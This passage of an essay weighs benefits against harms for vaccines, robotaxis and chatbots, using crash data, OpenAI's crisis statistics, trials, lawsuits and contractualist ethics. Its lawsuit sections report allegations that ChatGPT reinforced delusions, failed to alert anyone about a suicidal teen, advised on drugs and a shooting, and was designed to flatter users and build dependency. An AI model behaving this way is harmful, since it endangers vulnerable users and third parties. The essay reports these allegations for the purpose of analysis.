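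That ratio also depends on how much virus is circulating. If the infection rate doubles, a vaccine can prevent twice as many deaths but the risk of clots stays the same, so the ratio for people in their twenties would rise to 1.4. The European Medicines Agency therefore compared benefits and risks by age at high, medium and low infection rates. The UK's vaccination committee also considered the supply of other vaccines, because a 25-year-old could get a different vaccine only if one was available. Infection rates and vaccine supply could both change within months, and a restriction that was right when a regulator imposed it could then become wrong.

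### Releasing cars before they are nearly perfect

Vaccine regulators compare two present-day groups of people. When a technology improves through use, delaying its release also changes how good it will be and how many people will have it. Two researchers at RAND, an American research institute, modelled this for driverless cars in 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

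In one simulated future, self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020. They improve to about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of US driving after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040. People adopt these faster, reaching 80% of driving in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

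RAND's result depends less on learning from experience than one might expect. Cars on sale from 2020 become nearly perfect in 2035, only five years before the cars that regulators hold back. Much of the difference comes from adoption, which takes decades and can't begin until the cars are on sale. RAND's argument for early release is weaker for a product such as a chatbot, which can reach hundreds of millions of people within months, because a delay does not push back decades of adoption.

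The model also takes for granted that someone knows the first cars are 10% safer. RAND acknowledges that no accepted method existed for establishing this. If the cars were really 10% more dangerous, their early years would cost lives, and the case for release would rest entirely on later improvement. Nidhi Kalra, one of the two researchers, warned that a single crash could cause a backlash that stopped the whole industry, and thought the right time for release was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and nearly perfect. (RAND discloses that her husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, and says that he had no influence on the work.)

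### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, took a path between RAND's two scenarios. It kept ownership of its cars and opened one city at a time, starting in Phoenix in 2020. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles on its service with no human driver. Waymo publishes its crashes against an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

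| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

This is one fewer injury crash per 323,000 miles, an NNT measured in miles. The figure for serious injuries rests on only three observed crashes, but chance alone does not explain it. The true long-run number for that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%.

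The human estimates come from police-reported crashes in the same counties, and Waymo adjusts them to reflect the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for crashes not reported to the police. It doesn't do this for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes those comparisons somewhat less favourable to Waymo. The injury count includes anyone hurt in the crash, inside or outside the car, regardless of who was at fault.

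Waymo is measuring its own product, so an outside check matters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, published one in July 2026, titled *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in all reportable crashes was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, though on a small sample. The institute reached a similar injury figure by a different method, which strongly supports the general finding. It still relied on mileage data that Waymo provides voluntarily. Waymo's competitors don't provide theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate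 how often their cars crash.

Waymo's benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a careful, sober driver who switches to one reduces their risk by less than 82%. The fact that Waymo's cars are newer explains little of their advantage. Waymo cites an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general population of vehicles, and 90% fewer than recent models.

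Not every Waymo ride replaces a drive by a human. At an 82% lower crash rate, Waymo's cars could drive 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. Waymo writes that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before its service led to more crashes, which is too pessimistic where its rides replace driving. But a ride that replaces a train journey, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds some risk from the first mile.

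Driverless cars often crash with no passenger aboard to be hurt, which further complicates the comparison with human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that 52% of the driverless crashes in its data involved an empty car. In one comparison, somebody was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. The driverless figure was 44% when the car had a passenger, so empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. They explain much less of the difference in crash rates, because airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by the same 82%.

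The figures also leave out freeways. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the incidents recurred after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The department still allowed Waymo to operate on ordinary streets, restricting the service by type of road much as vaccine regulators had restricted a vaccine by age. A good average on city streets gave no evidence about the risk to construction workers on a freeway. Judging the service by its total number of crashes would also have been a mistake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving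 on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per mile fell.

Waymo states that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it reports them only together with serious injuries. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, which would give only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. Even a record of no deaths would barely be enough to show that its cars had a lower death rate. If they halved the rate, it would take roughly 2 billion miles to demonstrate it. The national rate is a crude guide to city streets, but a better one would not change the order of magnitude. The large drop in serious injuries makes a drop in deaths likely, but it does not rule out a rare kind of fatal failure that human drivers don't have.

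We may learn even less about cause from a single death. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after another car struck him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police statements in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The Waymo was involved, but the man might still have died if a human had been driving it. Other vehicles often hit driverless cars. In the more serious rear-end collisions that Jang studied, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers were equal.

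### The same weighing in court

American courts make a similar calculation when someone sues over a product's design. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court told juries to consider how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much that design would have cost, and how much less useful it would have made the product. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This rule partly reduces the problem of sellers measuring their own benefits, since a company that keeps poor records will have more trouble proving its case.

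Many other states require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, an approach the American Law Institute adopted in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. This compares the product with a better version of itself instead of with no product at all. Suppose the developer in the running example could end very long late-night conversations, which would halve the 100 cases the system causes but reduce the cases it prevents from 150 to 140. The original system passes the simple test because it prevents 50 more cases than it causes, but it could still be defective because the changed system would prevent 90 more than it causes. At $10 million per case, halving the harm would be worth about $5 per user per year, and a developer that refused a change costing less than that would need a good explanation.

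Sometimes no safer version exists. The Institute's earlier restatement, from 1965, calls such products "unavoidably unsafe". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could cause severe injuries but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal. A maker of such a product is not strictly liable for the harm if it prepares the product properly and gives adequate warnings. The doctrine also covers some new drugs whose safety nobody can yet assure, if experience so far justifies selling them.

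The case for giving AI developers the same protection is weak because they change their models and safeguards all the time, whereas the rabies vaccine could not be redesigned quickly. If a fix was available when the product was released, the danger was not unavoidable. It is also unsettled whether, or how far, American product liability law applies to chatbots.

The 1998 restatement has a more lenient rule for prescription drugs. A drug's design is defective only if no reasonable doctor who knew its risks and benefits would prescribe it to any class of patients. Under that rule, a vaccine that did more harm than good for people in their twenties but greatly benefited people in their sixties would not be defective, because the law relies on doctors to give it to the right people. A chatbot has no prescriber, and an age predictor with the error rates described earlier only partly fills that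 role, so it is a poor reason to give the chatbot's developer the same leniency.

People injured by a product that passes the test also have no claim for defective design, even though they are often not the people who benefit from it. Someone hit by a robotaxi, for example, may never have ridden in one. Congress addressed this problem for childhood vaccines in 1986 by creating a compensation fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that pays without proof of fault. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the same law bars design-defect suits against vaccine makers.

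A similar fund for the running example would need about $10 per user per year to pay $10 million for each of the 100 attributable cases, but these would be hard to identify among the 950 severe cases that occur among users in total. Paying for all 950 would cost $95 per user per year, and requiring each claimant to prove causation would exclude many of the people the fund was meant for. The vaccine programme handles this with a table of injuries that it presumes a vaccine caused if they appear within a set time after the dose, but someone who uses a chatbot every day has no comparable date to count from.

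## Chatbots and users in mental health crises

Weighing benefits against harms is much harder for a chatbot than for a vaccine or a robotaxi. The severe harms are mainly suicide and psychosis, which are common without chatbots, and death certificates do not record whether the person had been talking to one. OpenAI's October 2025 estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a crisis are the closest thing to a public count.

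### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

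To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and estimated how much of ChatGPT's real traffic fitted them. It gave no margin of error, and it warned that this was an initial analysis whose results might change materially and might not be comparable with later measurements. The 0.15% excludes people who only hint at suicide. OpenAI also counted messages, and found explicit or implicit indicators in 0.05% of them. At the same rates, a billion weekly users would include 1.5 million with signs of suicidal planning and 700,000 with signs of psychosis or mania, but both the users and the model have changed since 2025.

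All of these people were in apparent distress while using ChatGPT, but it may not have harmed them. Someone who types that they have planned their suicide may have made the plan before opening the app. OpenAI would count that person whether the conversation then made things worse, helped, or changed nothing. If ChatGPT became very good at comforting suicidal people, more of them might use it, and the percentage could rise while deaths fell.

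The figures don't show whether ChatGPT's users are more troubled than other people. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% could mean anything from 0.15% of users over a year, if the same people are counted every week, to 7.8%, if each week's users are different. The national figure falls within that range, so the rate among ChatGPT's users could be higher or lower than the national one.

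### Whether ChatGPT's answers improved

OpenAI published the estimates along with evidence that an update to GPT-5, which it made on 3 October 2025, had made ChatGPT's answers to people in distress much safer. The evidence is of three kinds:

| Kind of conversation | Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians (answers reviewed) | Share of acceptable answers in automated tests, before and after | Estimated fall in poor answers in real use |
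|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677) | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630) | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507) | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians' column compares the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5.

The clinicians' column is the most convincing because psychiatrists and psychologists judged the answers. They reviewed more than 1,800, all from difficult conversations. But OpenAI reported only the relative fall, and a 39% fall could be from 50 bad answers in 100 to about 30, or from 5 in 100 to 3. It also did not say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each answer.

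The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how many answers they rejected. If they rejected half, two people marking at random at the same rate would agree 50% of the time, and the midpoint of 74% is reasonably better. If they rejected only a fifth, random marking would produce 68% agreement, and 74% is hardly better. The disagreement suggests that clinicians have no settled view of what a chatbot should say to someone in crisis. It is no reason to think that OpenAI exaggerated the improvement, because random disagreement usually makes two models look more alike than they are.

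The automated tests deserve more suspicion because OpenAI built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal answers, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Almost any new model will look much better on questions chosen because the old model got them wrong. The tests for psychosis and emotional reliance were also new, and OpenAI had not run them on the August version before releasing it. On two existing self-harm tests, scores rose from 87% to 93% and from about 81% to 89%, so failures fell by a little under half. That is much less than the 90% fall in failures on the new psychosis test, and close to what the clinicians found.

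These tests also affect the earlier estimate that chatbots gave people in the United States about 4 million bad responses about suicide or self-harm in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues took the failure rates from OpenAI's difficult test conversations and applied them to everyone who raised the subject. They read those rates as about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. OpenAI states that error rates on its hard tests do not represent normal traffic, so the 4 million is probably too high, perhaps by a lot. The fall in the rate of bad responses may well be real, though.

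The third column, on real use, would be the most important one if outsiders could check it. Raicu reports in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024, has warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them. The figures may still be right, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI made a less flattering analysis or what one would have shown.

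None of the three columns measures users' health. Halving the number of bad answers might halve the deaths ChatGPT causes, if bad answers cause them. But if the harm comes from spending every night talking to a chatbot instead of sleeping or seeing friends, a model that gave only good answers could do nearly as much harm. A person in crisis can also ignore a good answer or be unharmed by a bad one.

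### Trials and case reports

The best evidence that a chatbot can improve people's mental health comes from a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by about half among the Therabot users with depression and by about 31% among those with anxiety, clearly more than in the waiting-list group.

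Comparison with a waiting list can make a treatment look more effective, because people who know they are getting nothing often improve less than people who get any attention. More importantly for a decision about ChatGPT, the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic, and staff watched the conversations. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. So the trial shows that a specialised chatbot under close supervision can help people who are ill but not in an acute crisis. It was too small to detect a rare harm. Even if none of the 106 users had suffered severe harm, the true risk could still have been nearly 3%, which is about 28,000 times the one-in-a-million risk in the running example.

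For general chatbots, the evidence is weaker and less encouraging. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more ended the study lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, and lonely people may have chosen to use it more. Every participant also had a chatbot, so the study can't show whether people would have been better off without one. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 21,000 people, found that daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but it can't show whether AI use was the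 cause.

Most evidence that chatbots cause or deepen delusions comes from individual cases. *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which had told her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can help bring on psychosis. The chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief, but not whether she would have become psychotic anyway.

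In a larger study, *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed compatible with harm, most often because it reinforced delusions. There are surely more such patients, since chatbot use is recorded only if a psychiatrist asks about it and writes down the answer. But some of the 38 might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot, and the study had no comparison group to test this. It also covered only people who were already psychiatric patients, whom a developer would call high-risk.

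Together, these studies make it likely that chatbots help some people and harm others, but they don't show how many people are helped for each person harmed.

### The private lawsuits

Much of what the public knows about individual deaths comes from lawsuits, in which each side selects what to present. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT failed to disengage when it should have, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed Raine's misuse of the product. It said that he had had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be largely accurate, because a chatbot can direct a user to help in many messages and still do harm in others.

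In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them. Five of the eight concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of these people were adults, so even perfect age prediction would have left them with the adult version.

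Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports his parents' account that he had no history of mental health problems and for nearly three years used ChatGPT only occasionally, for things like homework and cameras. They say he began asking it about Stoic philosophy in January. They allege that over three months it steered him towards nihilism, that he asked it directly about ending his life, and that it alerted nobody in the 23 days before he died. If they are right, his age would have been the only sign that he was vulnerable. He died more than six months after the October update, but his death does not show that the update failed, because it was reported to reduce poor answers by 65%, not to eliminate them.

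Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT gave them psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his existing delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. His claim may be easier to believe than theirs, but it may also be harder to prove because his illness could explain what happened.

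Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates are suing OpenAI. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Adams estate's suit, already under way in state court, did not justify dismissing or halting the Soelberg estate's suit. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams' death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's. He did not decide either question. As a third party, Adams would not appear in any count of distressed users, and nothing in the reports suggests that she had any say in the risk.

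In another case, the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose at 19, allege that ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drugs but began to do so after GPT-4o came out in 2024. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that he had used a version that is no longer available, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). The withdrawal of that version is relevant to a developer deciding whether ChatGPT should be available now, but a court still has to judge the version he used. It also makes the current risk harder to estimate from past deaths, because the model has changed by the time a case reaches court.

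By 1 December 2026 the coordinated group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Coordinating the suits does not decide their merits. An early dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI says, a service. If the court agrees with OpenAI, the families cannot rely on product liability law, which is stricter than ordinary negligence. The closest precedent, a case against the companion chatbot company Character.AI, is of limited help because the parties settled before the court reached the merits. Accounts of the case also differ. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) interprets it as holding that the chatbot was a product for claims about its design, whereas Mondaq's account describes the question as still open.

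### The states' lawsuits

State governments are mostly making a different argument. Florida, for example, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that it knowingly released and marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. On 28 September, the state's attorney general asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida or developing any new model without independent safeguards, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). The judge had not ruled by the end of September. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and that governments have an important role in setting safety standards.

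Florida also blames ChatGPT for helping the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. Police say he asked for and received advice about weapons and about where on campus he could kill the most people. WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT did not encourage him and only answered his questions. That distinction may matter legally, but useful answers endanger third parties as much as encouragement does.

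Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October. Their main charge is that OpenAI claimed without basis that a harmful product was safe (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states also allege that it designed models to flatter users and build dependency, and collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures* notes that the allegations may concern events before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. The states say the extra safeguards do not prove ChatGPT is now safe enough.

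Oregon followed on 17 November, seeking at least $2.035 billion. Its attorney general said no particular incident in Oregon had led to the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* also mentions a recent suit by California.

A claim of deception depends largely on what OpenAI told the public and what it knew. A state could therefore win even if ChatGPT prevents more suicides than it causes, and it could lose if OpenAI was honest about a product that does more harm than good. The private suits do depend on whether ChatGPT caused harm, but each concerns one person. Neither kind of case will produce a rate of harm, although the documents OpenAI has to hand over might help someone else estimate one.

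### What the FDA regulates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires evidence about health outcomes for only some chatbots. It treats software as a medical device when the maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease, and generally does not regulate low-risk products that promise only general wellness. A company that sold Therabot as a treatment for depression would need the agency's authorisation. OpenAI offers ChatGPT for general use and says it "is not a substitute for medical or mental health care".

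The FDA's advisers on digital health met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. They started from a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with depression, then considered how the risks would change if people could buy it without a prescription or if children used it. Their advice doesn't bind the agency. Mengesha and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI chatbot to diagnose, treat or cure a mental health disorder.

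People already use general chatbots for mental health support. Mengesha and colleagues cite an October 2025 survey in which 35% of US adults under 50 used AI tools for this at least once a week. They also suggest that people use general chatbots as health tools by default because healthcare organisations have been cautious in adopting AI. Woebot, an older therapy chatbot that relied mostly on scripted answers, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. So a developer that tests its chatbot as a treatment has to satisfy a regulator, while one that makes no medical claim can reach far more people in distress without running a trial. Requiring authorisation for every chatbot that someone might confide in would be unworkable, but the FDA could ask the makers of the largest ones for data on outcomes if Congress gave it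 the authority.

### The calculation nobody can yet make

For suicide, the calculation would be simple if someone had the inputs. Let $N$ be the number of users, $r_0$ the yearly suicide rate they would have without the chatbot, and $r_1$ their rate with it. The number of deaths the chatbot prevents in a year is

$$N\,(r_0 - r_1)$$

which is negative if it causes more than it prevents. The World Health Organization estimates that about 720,000 people die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 per 100,000. If a billion users resembled the world's population, about 90,000 of them would die by suicide every year without any chatbot. A chatbot that raised their risk by just 1% would cause 900 more deaths, and one that lowered it by 1% would prevent 900.

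Either number is far larger than the few dozen lawsuits, so the lawsuits are compatible with ChatGPT, on balance, preventing many deaths or causing many. The 900 deaths come to 0.9 per million users, almost exactly the risk in the running example. A harm of that size would be a scandal if anyone could see it, but it amounts to a 1% change in a rate that varies by much more than that between countries.

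| Input | What is known |
|---|---|
| Number of users | Over a billion, but without a public breakdown by age, illness and hours of use |
| Users in apparent crisis | OpenAI's weekly estimates from 2025, with no yearly total |
| Suicide rate without the chatbot | National rates, but not the rate for people like ChatGPT's users |
| Quality of the model's answers | OpenAI's own tests and clinicians' ratings |
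| Effect of those answers on suicide | Unknown, including whether it is good or bad |
| Other benefits and harms to mental health | Small trials of therapy chatbots, surveys and case reports |

The most important effect has not been measured, but a randomised experiment could measure part of it. When OpenAI introduces a safer version of ChatGPT, it could give that version to a random half of users some months before the rest. Researchers could then compare the two groups' hospital and death records, with users' consent. The experiment would not deliberately give anyone a worse model than they already had, but it would delay an improvement for half of users, which would be wrong if OpenAI were already confident that the new version saved lives.

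The experiment would need to record about 2,800 suicides, which would take about 31 million user-years, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in suicides. Detecting a 1% difference would take more than 3 billion user-years. Suicide attempts are perhaps twenty times as common as deaths, so detecting a 10% difference in attempts would take only about 1.6 million user-years. That is feasible for a product of ChatGPT's size, but only with OpenAI's cooperation and in countries where researchers can link people's records.

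Comparing two versions would show which one is safer, but not whether people are better off with ChatGPT than without it. To find that out, researchers could pay a random group of users to stop for a few weeks, as *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) did with Facebook users. Such a study would measure changes in mood and loneliness well enough, but it would be much too small to measure suicides. Comparing different weeks in the same person's life, which worked for the AstraZeneca vaccine, is also less reliable here, because a person who is becoming suicidal may well start talking to a chatbot more, whereas blood clots did not lead people to get vaccinated.

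Researchers could run the experiment with fewer people by enrolling patients who have recently left a psychiatric hospital, because their risk of suicide is many times higher than the general population's. The results would be valuable for those patients, but a developer could not use them to learn how its chatbot affects low-risk users, such as a healthy fifteen-year-old who asks about Stoicism.

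## Whether a small risk to everyone can be justified to each person

Suppose researchers ran those experiments and found that a chatbot prevents 150 deaths a year and causes 100. The parents of one of the 100 could accept every figure and still object, because saving 150 other people did nothing for their child. Their objection is even stronger if the benefit is only convenience, as when an analyst weighs 100 severe cases against $10 of value per user.

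Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), centers on this kind of objection. It holds that an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so a million people who would each lose a little can't pool their complaints to outweigh one person who would lose a lot. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) retells Scanlon's example of a worker called Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. The only way to save him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. It seems clear that we should interrupt the match, even though the annoyance of millions of viewers might add up to more than Jones's pain.

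In that example we know what will happen to everyone, but a developer releasing an AI system may know that somebody will be harmed and not know who. Contractualists disagree about whether people's complaints should then depend on their prospects before the outcome is known (ex ante) or on what they end up suffering (ex post).

### Three vaccines

The standard test case comes from Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015). A virus will kill one million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one vaccine can be produced. The table scores each child's life from 0 (death) to 10 (full health), and life with a paralysed leg scores 8. The size of a child's complaint is the number of points by which their life falls below 10.

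| Vaccine | What happens to the million children | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg vaccine | All survive, each with one leg permanently paralysed | 2 | 2 |
| Lottery vaccine | Each has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying | 0.01 | 10 |
| Genotype vaccine | 999,000 stay healthy, and 1,000 identified children die because the vaccine can't work for them | 10 | 10 |

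A contractualist picks the vaccine against which the strongest individual complaint is weakest. Ex ante, the lottery vaccine is best and the genotype vaccine is worst. Ex post, the leg vaccine is best and the other two are about equally bad, since some children die under each. (The lottery vaccine has about an $e^{-1000}$ chance of saving all million children.) Frick thinks the ex post ranking leaves out the difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing who will die.

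### The argument from a single child

The main argument for the ex ante view starts with one child, Ann. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets it out with numbers:

1. If Ann were the only child, we should choose whatever is best for her, given what we know.
2. The leg vaccine gives her a life worth 8. The lottery vaccine has an expected value of $0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times 0 = 9.99$, so it is better for her.
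3. Each of the million children faces the same options and odds as Ann.
4. The lottery vaccine therefore gives every child the best prospects.
5. If one option gives everyone better prospects than any alternative, we should choose it.

It follows that we should choose the lottery vaccine, even though about 1,000 children will die. We can tell every family, "We did what was in your own best interest."

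The first four steps are hard to deny. The lottery vaccine would be preferred even if a paralysed leg were a very minor burden, as long as life with it was worth less than 9.99. Ex post contractualists reject the fifth step, because we know from the start that some child will have a complaint of 10. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) reports Frick's reply, in which a child, Clara, is the only one to take the lottery vaccine, and she dies. She was unlucky, but she has no grounds for complaint. A child who dies in the mass programme faced the same risk, and it would be strange if that child had a stronger complaint merely because other children were taking the same gamble.

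The argument also applies to the running example if every user faces the same risk. A one-in-a-million annual risk of a harm valued at $10 million has an expected cost of $10 a year for each user. If the product is worth $50 a year to each of them, releasing it is in everyone's interest. A cost-benefit calculation gives the same answer. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried says that the ex ante view "proves too little" for this reason, since people who choose by their own prospects will usually choose whatever maximises the total benefit. She says the ex post view "proves too much", because nearly every useful activity gravely harms somebody, who could then veto it. Both criticisms are largely right, but the ex ante view differs from a cost-benefit calculation when some people face much worse prospects than others, because the developer then has to justify the release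 to the person with the worst prospects.

Most AI products also differ from the lottery vaccine in that the people they harm, like the 100 in the running example, would otherwise have been fine. The children the vaccine fails to protect would have died of the virus anyway. This difference matters to anyone who thinks causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, but the argument from Ann leaves it out because it is based only on prospects.

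### Doomed children nobody can identify

Rüger objects that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance. Suppose a laboratory has tested all the children and found exactly 1,000 for whom the genotype vaccine will fail, but its computer breaks down before anyone sees their names. As far as anyone can tell, each child has a 0.1% chance of dying, so the ex ante contractualist has to prefer the genotype vaccine to the leg vaccine. If a technician then recovers the names, the ex ante contractualist has to prefer the leg vaccine, even though neither the vaccines nor the children have changed.

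In his other example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes a bystander choose which the villain will shoot at. One box is made of ordinary glass, and shooting at it will kill the person inside. The other 25 are made of heavy glass, and shooting at them will permanently disfigure the people inside with flying debris, lowering the value of each life from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see who is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will spare that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante contractualist must then let somebody die to save 25 people from disfigurement. With fewer than 20 people in the heavy boxes, the ex ante contractualist would have to spare the person in the ordinary box instead. Rüger concludes that the ex ante view lets small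 harms to many people outweigh a death, which contractualism was supposed to prevent.

Frick had already discussed a similar case, in which a very expensive test could identify the doomed children. He argued that giving the vaccine without testing is justifiable to each child, because there are "justifiable limits on the resources" that others must spend on learning about the children. He also accepts that numbers can affect each person's prospects, but denies that this amounts to adding up different people's complaints. This is a reasonable defence of a doctor who must act on incomplete information, but applied to the glass boxes, it means accepting the conclusion that Rüger finds unacceptable.

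Steuwer defends a version of the ex ante view on which this kind of ignorance is no excuse. In his examples, a pathogen will kill millions unless a government chooses one of two remedies. The first will cause Bob Johnson, a man in Florida, to lose his leg. The second will spread dust over 40 million Californians and kill the one who has a certain genetic predisposition. Steuwer thinks this person already faces certain death under the second remedy and so has a full complaint, even though nobody knows who it is. The government should therefore choose the first remedy. If a truly random wheel picked the victim instead, no Californian would face more than a 1-in-40-million risk, and the government could permissibly impose that risk.

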